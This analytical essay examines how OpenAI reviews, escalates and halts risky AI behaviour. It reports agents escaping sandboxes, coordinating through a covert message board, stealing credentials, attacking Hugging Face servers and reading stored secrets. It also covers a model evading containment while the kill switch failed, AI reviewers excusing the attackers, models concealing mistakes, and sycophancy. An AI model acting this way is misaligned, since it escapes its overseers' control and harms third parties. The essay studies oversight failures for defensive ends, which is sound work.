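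If the team cannot keep up, its utilisation is above 1. How far above depends on the team's size and how many of those millions of messages a person is supposed to read. The delay matters more here than in most queues because someone can carry out a threat while the message waits for review.

OpenAI's published results don't show how much its reviewers have to read. The company made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). If one in 12 reviewed conversations led to a referral, staff read about 2,400 conversations that quarter. If one in 1,000 did, they read 200,000, which would need dozens of people rather than a handful.

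Adding reviewers would not prevent every failure. Lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that OpenAI staff noticed the danger, debated internally whether to warn the authorities, and decided not to (Mother Jones, 2026).

Users can report problems, but those reports also wait in a queue. The campaign group CCDH found that OpenAI left 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content unanswered (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). Somebody may have read a report without replying to it, so the figure is better evidence of how often OpenAI replies than of how often it reviews reports.

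Conversations can also be too long for a reviewer to read in full. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded over nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. This one user's transcripts run to more than a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in them. A reviewer with 8 minutes would have to judge the case from a few flagged messages, which may look merely odd to someone who doesn't know that they continued for weeks.

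OpenAI pays people to read users' prompts in order to improve its models, according to leaked documents reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) puts their number in the hundreds. A contractor who rates answers could not simply move to judging threats of violence. But a company that can organise hundreds of readers for product quality could presumably train more than a tiny group for safety, so the size of the safety team is at least partly a choice.

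### The computing cost of monitoring

OpenAI plans to rely on people even less for ChatGPT, using fully automated systems to detect safety problems. Only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, may reach a small, vetted team of human reviewers. This protects users' privacy and makes the reviewers' workload depend almost entirely on how well the automated systems sort cases.

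The usual way to sort alerts with less effort is in stages. In the example with 1,090 alerts, suppose a second, more thorough program checks each one, keeping 90 per cent of the real alerts and discarding 90 per cent of the false ones. Reviewers now receive 81 real alerts and 100 false ones. Precision rises from 8 to 45 per cent and reading time falls from 145 hours to 24, but nine more harmful sessions go unseen by any person. The calculation assumes that the second program is just as accurate on the harmless sessions that the first wrongly flagged. If the two programs tend to make the same mistakes, more false alarms will remain.

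OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system of this type for models in training and testing. The company expanded the system after its models broke into Hugging Face. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and its available reasoning. Only a likely violation of a critical security boundary sets off the highest-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams.

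OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as running the models it monitors, though the share varies a lot between workloads. Monitoring would therefore take up at most about a sixth of a computing cluster, because it adds 20 units of compute to every 100 units of monitored work, and some of the cluster's work is not monitored. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates the share as a fifth. OpenAI told *The Register* that it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

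Twenty per cent is a large overhead for a safeguard that brings in no revenue, and a developer under competitive pressure will be tempted to narrow its coverage. Before the change, OpenAI concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. The estimate also leaves out the cost of staff time. That cost depends on the precision of the last stage, since three teams can answer a page every few weeks, but 50 a night would leave them no time for other work.

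### What AI-assisted review adds

Besides raising alerts, automated investigators read whole transcripts and describe what appears to have gone wrong, which used to be the reviewers' job. OpenAI uses AI judges to diagnose misbehaviour across millions of conversations in multiple languages, more than any human team could read. The judges explain each problem, quote the evidence and estimate the effect on the user. They have detected problems that users complained about openly, problems suggested only by a slight change of tone, and problems that users apparently did not notice. The quotations are particularly useful because a reviewer can check one in seconds without reading the whole conversation.

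The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was a harder test of this kind of help. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, reports that three outside investigators working for METR, with six days on site, collected about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels, which would take one person 27 years to read at a novel a day. The investigators therefore had AI agents do much of the analysis, using the equivalent of $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied.

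The AI analysts sometimes took the side of the agents they were investigating. One failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second AI then suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was an unauthorised message board where the agents were plotting together. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

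Albergotti concludes that using AI to counter AI was tried in the real world and fell short. He reports that the reviewing AI sometimes read the material charitably, but not how often, and the investigators caught the cases he describes. Without AI, they would have had to leave nearly all of the material unread. The episode is evidence against using a second AI as the only check on the first, because both accepted the attackers' version of events.

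People therefore still have to check facts outside the transcript, above all whether anyone with authority approved what the agent did. They also have to review cases that the AI dismissed. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen dismissed cases and finds nothing wrong, the true share of missed problems is probably below 1 per cent. That is reassuring for a common fault but nearly useless for a rare one. In the example with a million sessions, the detector missed 10 harmful sessions among the almost 999,000 it passed, so someone who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any. Testing with seeded errors takes far less work, and here the errors should include the excuses that attackers write down for one another.

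### Who does the reviewing

The staffing calculation counts hours, but who supplies them also matters a good deal. Fourteen full-time reviewers provide as much time as 70 people who each spend a fifth of their week reviewing. However, the 70 have deadlines in their other jobs and will tend to put off reviewing just before a product launch, when there is most to review.

Interviews from before the current generation of agents suggest that a dedicated post protects a reviewer's hours but does not by itself make colleagues listen. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry. Many said they did this work on their own initiative, on top of an official role, and that their performance reviews did little to reward it. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied technology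 workers assigned to bring ethics into product development. Even these workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches and numerical targets, and frequent reorganisations cut them off from the knowledge and relationships they needed.

People who review as a sideline do have the advantage of knowing the product. That knowledge also matters when an organisation chooses between a central team and reviewers in each product team. If the 14 reviewers from the earlier example are split into seven pairs, each with a seventh of the 600 alerts, utilisation is still 95 per cent, but the average wait rises from 10 minutes to 78, because one pair can have a backlog while another has nothing to do. If reviewers who know the product need only 6 minutes per alert instead of 8, the average wait for the pairs falls to about 6 minutes, which is shorter than the central team's. So for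 routine alerts the choice depends largely on how much time local knowledge saves, which an organisation can measure in a week.

Assessments of whether a new model could cause a catastrophe are few, but each takes weeks, and the main concern is whether anyone combines the findings on separate risks. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did this work. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report. OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its story. In both accounts, senior staff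 in existing teams are now responsible for the separate risks.

The argument for a single team is that it can see all of a model's risks together, and that everyone knows who made the decision if the model later does harm. The specialists now work in teams that also have to ship products. The Next Web counts this as the third safety group that OpenAI has broken up, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams. Workers in the study by Ali and colleagues found repeated changes of this kind very damaging. But a central team's warnings can go unheeded because its members assess models that others build. A biologist who works next to the engineers may hear about a problem earlier and have a better idea of how to fix it.

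Later events give some support to the defenders of the change. On 7 August OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. So the company could still reach an unwelcome judgement and act on it after July. But the Hugging Face attack had just made the danger obvious, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision, which may have owed little to the new structure. A harder test would be a model whose cyber and biological risks each look tolerable to the specialist in charge but are dangerous in combination. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, Jain would be responsible for spotting this, and her success would depend on whether she has the time and staff to consider the risks in all three areas together.

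## How warnings reach people who can act

OpenAI's head of safety can weigh several risks together only if people escalate their findings to her. Whoever notices a problem has to judge how serious it looks and decide whom to tell. Somebody also has to connect it with what other teams have noticed.

Many organisations use a severity scale to determine who hears about a problem and how quickly. A minor fault might wait in a queue until next week, while a major one means calling a manager at night. With a scale, the engineer on duty doesn't have to decide alone whether a problem justifies the call. But the engineer still has to pick the level, which is hard when the people who wrote the scale never imagined the problem.

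OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble three times in the weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At least once, they correctly understood what the models were doing and still let them continue.

### Three warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026, with a dated list of events. The models were working as agents in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the rest of the network. OpenAI intended most of the agents to work alone, and many to have no internet access. From 12 May, agents in training runs left notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages. The notes grew into a message board where agents in separate runs exchanged requests and, later, methods and credentials.

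Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, how it classified what it saw, or whom it told. A rule that such sightings must go to both security and alignment staff would have had its greatest effect at this point, because the models were still in training. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use, and by then repairing the service could not undo what the model had learned.

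On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks other machines for open connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. They found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a port sweep may not have seemed alarming in a test of hacking ability. The staff also seem not to have known that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before. A rule to stop any evaluation that reaches outside its sandbox would have ended the run two weeks before the intrusion.

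Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. Within about a day, they took it offline, revoked credentials, closed the holes they knew about and brought up a rebuilt version. But the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know that the message board existed, and they did not see the significance of agents communicating with one another. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. If restarting them had required an explanation of why the agents had attacked the service, someone would have had a reason to look up the finding of 27 June.

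By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI noticed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when the agents were already attacking OpenAI's own systems, the security tool raised an alert about unusual use of Artifactory credentials. Responders began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later, at 17:37, and in that time agents read 956 stored secrets. (OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.) On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging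 Face again. It had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

Most of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covered only 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the sighting in late May.

### Judging how serious a warning is

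The May sighting did little damage, because the early notes were mostly requests for missing files. It was still serious, because it showed that the isolation OpenAI was relying on to make its tests of dangerous abilities safe had failed. A scale based on damage will put nearly every early warning at the bottom, since early warnings arrive before the damage.

A scale for AI agents could instead be based on the control that the agent got around and what would happen if every other copy of the model did the same. That scenario would be far-fetched for human staff but is realistic for agents, because many copies run at once, and in this case they were teaching one another.

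The category that staff assign to a finding also matters, because it determines who receives it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the incident primarily as a security issue. It later came to see the intrusion as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not intend) to solve hard tasks. Security engineers look for the vulnerability and fix it, as they did on 5 and 6 July. Alignment researchers would probably have asked why a message board was useful to the agents.

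The answer was in the messages. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with an apparently impossible task and a large reasoning budget rarely gave up, and they looked for help elsewhere. In quality management terms, closing the hole in Artifactory was therefore a correction. A corrective action would have addressed the cause, either the impossible tasks or the training that had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles.

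Sending every finding to both groups would double the reading. Sending both groups only the findings about behaviour that should have been impossible, such as an isolated agent receiving a message, would add less.

### Joining what separate teams know

Each warning may look weak to the team that receives it, even if together they are strong. The arithmetic uses likelihood ratios. A signal's likelihood ratio (L) is how many times more probable the signal is if there is a serious problem than if there is none. For independent signals,

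odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

In an invented example, about one evaluation in 1,000 has a serious containment failure, and the organisation stops a run when the probability of such a failure reaches 10 per cent.

| Evidence | Combined ratio | Probability of a serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents seen exchanging messages | 20 | 2% |
| Port sweep traced to the evaluation | 20 | 2% |
| Shared service taken over | 50 | 5% |
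| All three, if independent | 20,000 | 95% |
| All three, if they overlap | 300 | 23% |

If three teams each had one signal, they would all follow the rule correctly and let the run continue, whereas one person with all three signals would stop it. The last row is more realistic than the row above it because all three signals came from the same agents using the same service, so each later signal adds less (20 × 3 × 5). The probability is still more than twice the threshold.

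Companies can connect related warnings without creating a new department. All three of OpenAI's warnings involved Artifactory, though one team saw messages, another a port sweep and another an outage. If staff had recorded each finding under that name, the responders who opened the incident on 5 July could have found the earlier ones with a single search. This assumes that the team in May wrote its finding down and that the responders had permission to read it. Companies often restrict access to security investigations for good reasons, so someone with access to all of them needs to be responsible for searching.

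Different companies can also hold different parts of a warning. By 17 July, Hugging Face was investigating an attack, and OpenAI had recently rebuilt a service that its own agents had taken over. The companies did not connect the two incidents until they compared credentials on 20 July. OpenAI's enquiry on 17 July was about harm to its data, so OpenAI had no particular reason to mention its agents.

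### Whether the warnings are clear only in hindsight

People judge a decision more harshly when they know it ended badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to assess cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of ratings that found the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

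Anyone who reads OpenAI's timeline today knows how the incident ended. OpenAI seems undecided about how much to concede. It writes in the technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should" instead of "could" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day.

To judge the staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. If responders had already traced 500 port sweeps to hacking evaluations and found no harm, letting the next one run would be understandable. The technical report doesn't give this count for port sweeps or for sightings of agents exchanging messages. OpenAI has reported that a separate monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by deliberate tests, and none at the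 highest level. This suggests that few alerts are emergencies, but those agents were doing different work.

Some similar behaviour did less harm. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes another case in which models used Artifactory to exchange requests and answers between separate training samples. But OpenAI chose which incidents to disclose, so nobody can work out from them how often such incidents happen.

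The hindsight objection is strongest for the sighting in May, about which little is known. It is weaker for 27 June, because hindsight makes it seem that people should have noticed something, and the responders in June did notice the message board and the route into the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the company as having missed and failed to act on several warnings, but these responders did not miss anything obvious. If they made a mistake, it was in deciding how to respond to what they found.

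By a rough calculation, staff would have needed a record of 41 similar alerts in a row, all harmless, to justify that decision. Suppose that an unnecessary stop loses one day and that failing to stop a real problem loses 14 days, the length of OpenAI's pause in some of its training in August. Stopping is then worthwhile if more than one alert in 14 is real. After 41 harmless alerts in a row, staff could be 95 per cent confident that the share is lower than this. The true requirement is probably higher, because the calculation leaves out the harm to Hugging Face and because losing a day of one evaluation matters less than losing a day of training.

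Even a long record might mislead, because most of it would come from weaker models, and a port sweep by last year's model is poor evidence of what this year's model will do. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected.

Stopping in June might also have achieved little by itself. OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity evaluations in early July, and the agents were online again within a day of the restart. A pause gives people time to ask what is going on, but in July the people in charge lacked the facts that would have led them to ask.

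### The foam strike on Columbia

NASA had a similar failure in January 2003, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board documented in detail. About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day but could not tell whether it had caused damage. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the military might have been able to take.

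None of the requests succeeded. The team assessing the damage had sent one through its own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked other managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for pictures, found that nobody did, and had the request dropped. The engineers learned that they would have to show a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the pictures that would have shown the damage. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email saying the refusal bordered on irresponsible, but did not send it to the managers. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

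The board published the figures that are missing from OpenAI's report. Cameras had recorded foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. Foam had come off the same part of the tank, the left bipod ramp, on seven known flights including Columbia's. Managers had therefore seen six such losses that did not end in disaster, which gives the hindsight objection some force. But six harmless cases are weak evidence of safety, because they are consistent with a chance of disaster as high as 39 per cent each time (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence).

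Managers nevertheless came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. When foam struck a booster in October 2002, they did not classify the loss as an in-flight anomaly, although they had classified earlier losses from that part of the tank that way. Columbia was lost two flights later. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described this pattern in her 1996 study of the Challenger disaster and called it the normalisation of deviance. People gradually accept a departure from the design as normal because nothing bad has followed from it. An organisation that lets agents probe its network because earlier probing did no harm may be doing the same.

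NASA's managers knew that foam had hit the wing, and the engineers below them wanted to escalate their concern but could not get it accepted. At OpenAI, by contrast, the leaders did not know about the message board, and the on-call staff in June apparently saw no need for a stop. NASA's engineers needed a route around the managers and a lower burden of proof. Neither would have helped OpenAI much on 27 June, because there is no sign that anyone was trying to object. A rule that took the choice away from the person on duty would have been more useful.

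### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had a channel for warnings, at least on paper. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from 28 May, two days after the sighting of the message board. The framework's AI Safety Incident Response Plan provides for incidents to be flagged through automated monitoring, employee escalation or user feedback, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But employees seem to have lacked a rule about which problems they had to escalate.

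The technical report describes a protocol for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI is adding to the same plan so that security, safety and alignment staff follow one procedure. The protocol will name the teams that must take part in a response and specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. It will also define severity levels, with a required response for each, and list behaviours that trigger escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls. At least one of these three would have applied to each of the warnings.

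| Warning | Days before the intrusion | Matching trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access, around 26 May | About 46 | Boundary, coordination |
| Port sweep traced to the evaluation, 27 June | 14 | Boundary, coordination |
| Artifactory taken over, 5 July | 6 | Boundary |

OpenAI wrote the list after the incident, so the good fit is not surprising. The other incidents it disclosed in September are a better test. One agent searched public code for leaked passwords, which would probably set off a trigger. But models in training also tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data, and neither behaviour involves a boundary or another agent. The full list may cover these cases, since OpenAI presents the three behaviours as examples. Adding a general trigger for anything the staff cannot explain would be safer, though it would cause more false alarms. OpenAI warns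 in its summary that future incidents may not resemble this one.

OpenAI also expects a lot from better detection, and says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so their success on that incident is weak evidence that they would catch the next one. People had also seen the message board more than six weeks before the breach, so an earlier page would have helped only if the person who received it had taken it more seriously than the on-call staff did in June.

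The reporting procedure announced in September gives warnings another route. Any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment for safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a system for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones will take longer. Employees who think an incident should be disclosed can appeal to senior leadership if overruled. These deadlines apply to public disclosure and would be far too slow for stopping an agent. The procedure could still bring a finding from the security team to alignment researchers, provided that someone recognises it as possible misalignment. On 27 June, a responder who saw only a noisy hacking test would have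 had no reason to use it.

OpenAI could measure whether staff now recognise such cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the ways the company evaluates its monitors. The company could run similar tests on the people who receive the alerts. An organiser would give the on-call engineer a disguised version of the June alert, give another team a disguised version of the May sighting, and tell neither about the other. The test would measure the share of planted warnings that reach someone with the power to stop the run, how long they take, and whether anyone connects the two warnings.

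## Who may stop a system or overrule a reviewer

A warning can reach the right person and still not stop anything, because that person may only be allowed to advise whoever makes the decision. Some reviewers can veto something, such as a launch, even if everyone else wants it. Some can pause something that is already running. Somebody else then has to lift the pause, and the people who want to restart have to make the case for it.

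The difference shows when people disagree or when nobody answers.

| Reviewer's power | If the manager disagrees | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The activity goes ahead | The activity goes ahead |
| Veto | The activity does not start | It starts, unless the rules require the reviewer's approval |
| Trigger a pause | The activity stops until someone with authority restarts it | The activity stays stopped |

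A veto suits scheduled decisions, such as a launch. It is little use when an agent starts misbehaving overnight and someone has to be able to pause it immediately. The power to pause is also easier to give to junior staff, because their manager can lift a mistaken pause the next day, whereas the company may lose a product to a mistaken veto.

A reviewer's formal powers can differ from their actual power, though. An adviser effectively has a veto if their boss always agrees with them, while a reviewer with a formal veto has little real power if they expect to lose their job for using it.

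### When a pause is worth its cost

Pausing is worthwhile when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the pause prevents a harm, L is the loss it would avoid, and C is the cost of pausing. If a pause costs $0.5 million and the possible loss is $50 million, the two sides are equal when p is 1 per cent. Reviewers who see a 3 per cent chance of preventing that loss should therefore pause, even though they will usually turn out to have paused for nothing.

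The probability that something is wrong can be higher than p, because a pause may come too late to prevent the loss. If a pause would prevent the loss in only half of the cases where something is wrong, that probability has to be above 2 per cent to justify pausing.

The threshold also depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose that the $0.5 million is the cost of one day. Half an hour then costs about $10,000, which is worth paying for one chance in 4,800 of avoiding the loss. Two weeks cost $7 million and require a chance of 14 per cent. So staff should be quick to stop and should repeat the calculation as they learn more. (This assumes that the cost builds up evenly. Restarting a large training run may be expensive however short the interruption.)

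The company usually pays for the pause, while other people may suffer much of the harm. If only $5 million of the $50 million loss would fall on the company, and it considers only its own finances, it will not pause until the probability of the loss reaches 10 per cent. Hugging Face, for example, had nothing to gain from the evaluation that led OpenAI's models to attack it, and had no say in whether the evaluation continued.

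Many harms, most obviously deaths, also have no agreed value. Reviewers who read private conversations, or pass them to the police, do harm that nobody counts. Stopping a useful system can be harmful too, since a hospital that switches off its program for detecting bleeding misses the cases the program would have found. And p is a guess, often made by people who want the work to continue. The rule is still useful for exposing bad reasons. For example, "We are fairly sure it is harmless" is a poor reason to continue if being wrong would do a hundred times as much harm as stopping.

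### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had testers who could advise against a launch but not prevent one. On 24 and 25 April the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

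Before each launch, OpenAI has experienced model designers talk to the new version, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". Some reported that the updated model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the designers' impressions alone. It released the update and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

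Simon Willison, a programmer who commented on OpenAI's account the day it appeared, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks (Willison, 2025). The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating to measure success. Because the model had been trained partly to win users' approval, its success in the test was no evidence that it was not too eager to please.

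Giving the testers a veto might not have changed the outcome, because someone who thinks a model seems slightly off may well hesitate to block its launch. The power to delay the update for a few days would have suited them better. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so a delay would have done little harm, and somebody could have used the time to find out what the testers had noticed.

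Instead, the company found out about the problem from users. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. The company began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress, and they had not blocked launches directly. The promise gives testers' opinions more weight but does not give them a veto. OpenAI writes only that "we decided" when describing the April decision, so a reader cannot tell who overruled the testers or whether that person had any responsibility for safety.

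### The Tumbler Ridge account

Two months later, OpenAI's reviewers had to decide whether to tell the police about a user. On 10 February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

After the attack, OpenAI confirmed that its automated tools and investigators had identified the account in June 2025 and that it had banned the account for misuse connected with violence. The company also confirmed that it had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided not to. Its threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had found no credible or imminent planning. OpenAI defended its high threshold by saying that too many referrals would intrude on users' privacy and could distress young people and their families.

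The *Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had debated the case and that some had urged leaders to contact the police. Victims' families allege in lawsuits that leaders overruled the safety staff. OpenAI has said the case fell below the threshold, which could be true whether the decision was unanimous or bitterly disputed. If the families are right, the reviewers could ban a user but could only advise on warning anyone outside the company.

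The pause rule can be adapted to this decision, although the harms here are not naturally measured in money. Suppose a society would accept police visits to 1,000 harmless users to prevent one such attack, and that a visit prevents the attack half the time. A referral is then worthwhile if there is more than a one in 500 chance that the user is planning an attack. OpenAI's "imminent and credible" standard presumably requires a much higher chance. Someone who would accept only 20 unnecessary visits per attack prevented would want a threshold of about one in ten, which is perhaps closer to OpenAI's. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to weigh privacy against lives, and a company's safety staff have no special authority to settle that.

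Letting any one reviewer refer a case alone would not obviously help either, because with a dozen reviewers, the most worried one would in effect set the policy. It might be better for someone outside the company's management to decide disputed cases under a published rule.

OpenAI changed its criteria within weeks of the attack. In a letter to the Canadian government, it said that staff could now refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts would help with difficult cases. It also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. The company said it would have referred the attacker's account under the new criteria. It had also discovered that the attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account after reviewers banned the first.

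### Pausing unless someone can dismiss the alarm

In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a default-to-pause rule for the highest-priority alerts from its monitoring system. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol uses tools.

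OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so uncertainty leads to a pause. NASA's engineers, by contrast, had to prove that they needed pictures of Columbia's wing, and their uncertainty counted against them. A pause could have made a large difference on 19 July, when OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets in the five and a half hours between an alert and the start of the shutdown. If they read at a steady pace, stopping them 30 minutes after the alert would have limited them to about 87.

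This arrangement has some weaknesses. OpenAI "expects" the teams to pause the activity, which is weaker than requiring them to, and it doesn't say whether one team may do so if the other two object. Because all three teams receive the same alert, each may assume that another will act. The activity also continues while they investigate. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying, so a model could continue for about an hour before anyone has to stop it.

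It may be better to stop first and investigate afterwards. In the earlier example, a half-hour pause costs about $10,000. Even if only a tenth of the $50 million loss would occur in that half-hour, stopping immediately is worthwhile if more than one alarm in 480 is real. A monitoring system whose highest-priority alarms were real less often than that would be useless anyway. The argument fails if restarting is very expensive, or if frequent interruptions lead researchers to demand less sensitive monitors.

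OpenAI has since moved towards automatic stops. Its guidelines of 28 September require a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. This covers an engineer who misses the alert, but not one who acknowledges it and does nothing. By November, OpenAI was also automatically stopping jobs if its monitors detected that a model in training had reached the internet, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Automatic stops suit boundaries this clear, but no program could have applied such a rule to testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off.

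An order to stop a system also has to work. On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch then failed. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, also mentions an alert that did not lead to the expected stop.

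OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system that connects to every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models' output if it goes down itself. The sec‌ond feature applies the default-to-pause principle to the halt system.

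The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic rule decides to intervene. In July, most of the delay came before that decision, so a faster switch would not have shortened that part. Control Room addresses the September failure, when the stop itself did not work, and makes pausing easier by giving staff one place to do it.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards that a model needs. But OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

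The committee also began as an adviser to the full board when OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024. One of the four directors leading it was Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine. Altman left the committee that September (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). OpenAI then said the committee could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*, a copy of a report by The Verge, points out that the members also sit on the company's board, which makes it unclear how independent they are.

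In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the committee, which Zico Kolter chairs. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, including the company that sells its products. Christiano's expertise should make it harder for managers to reassure the committee with a weak argument. But directors who do not work at the company can delay a release only if somebody tells them about the problem in time.

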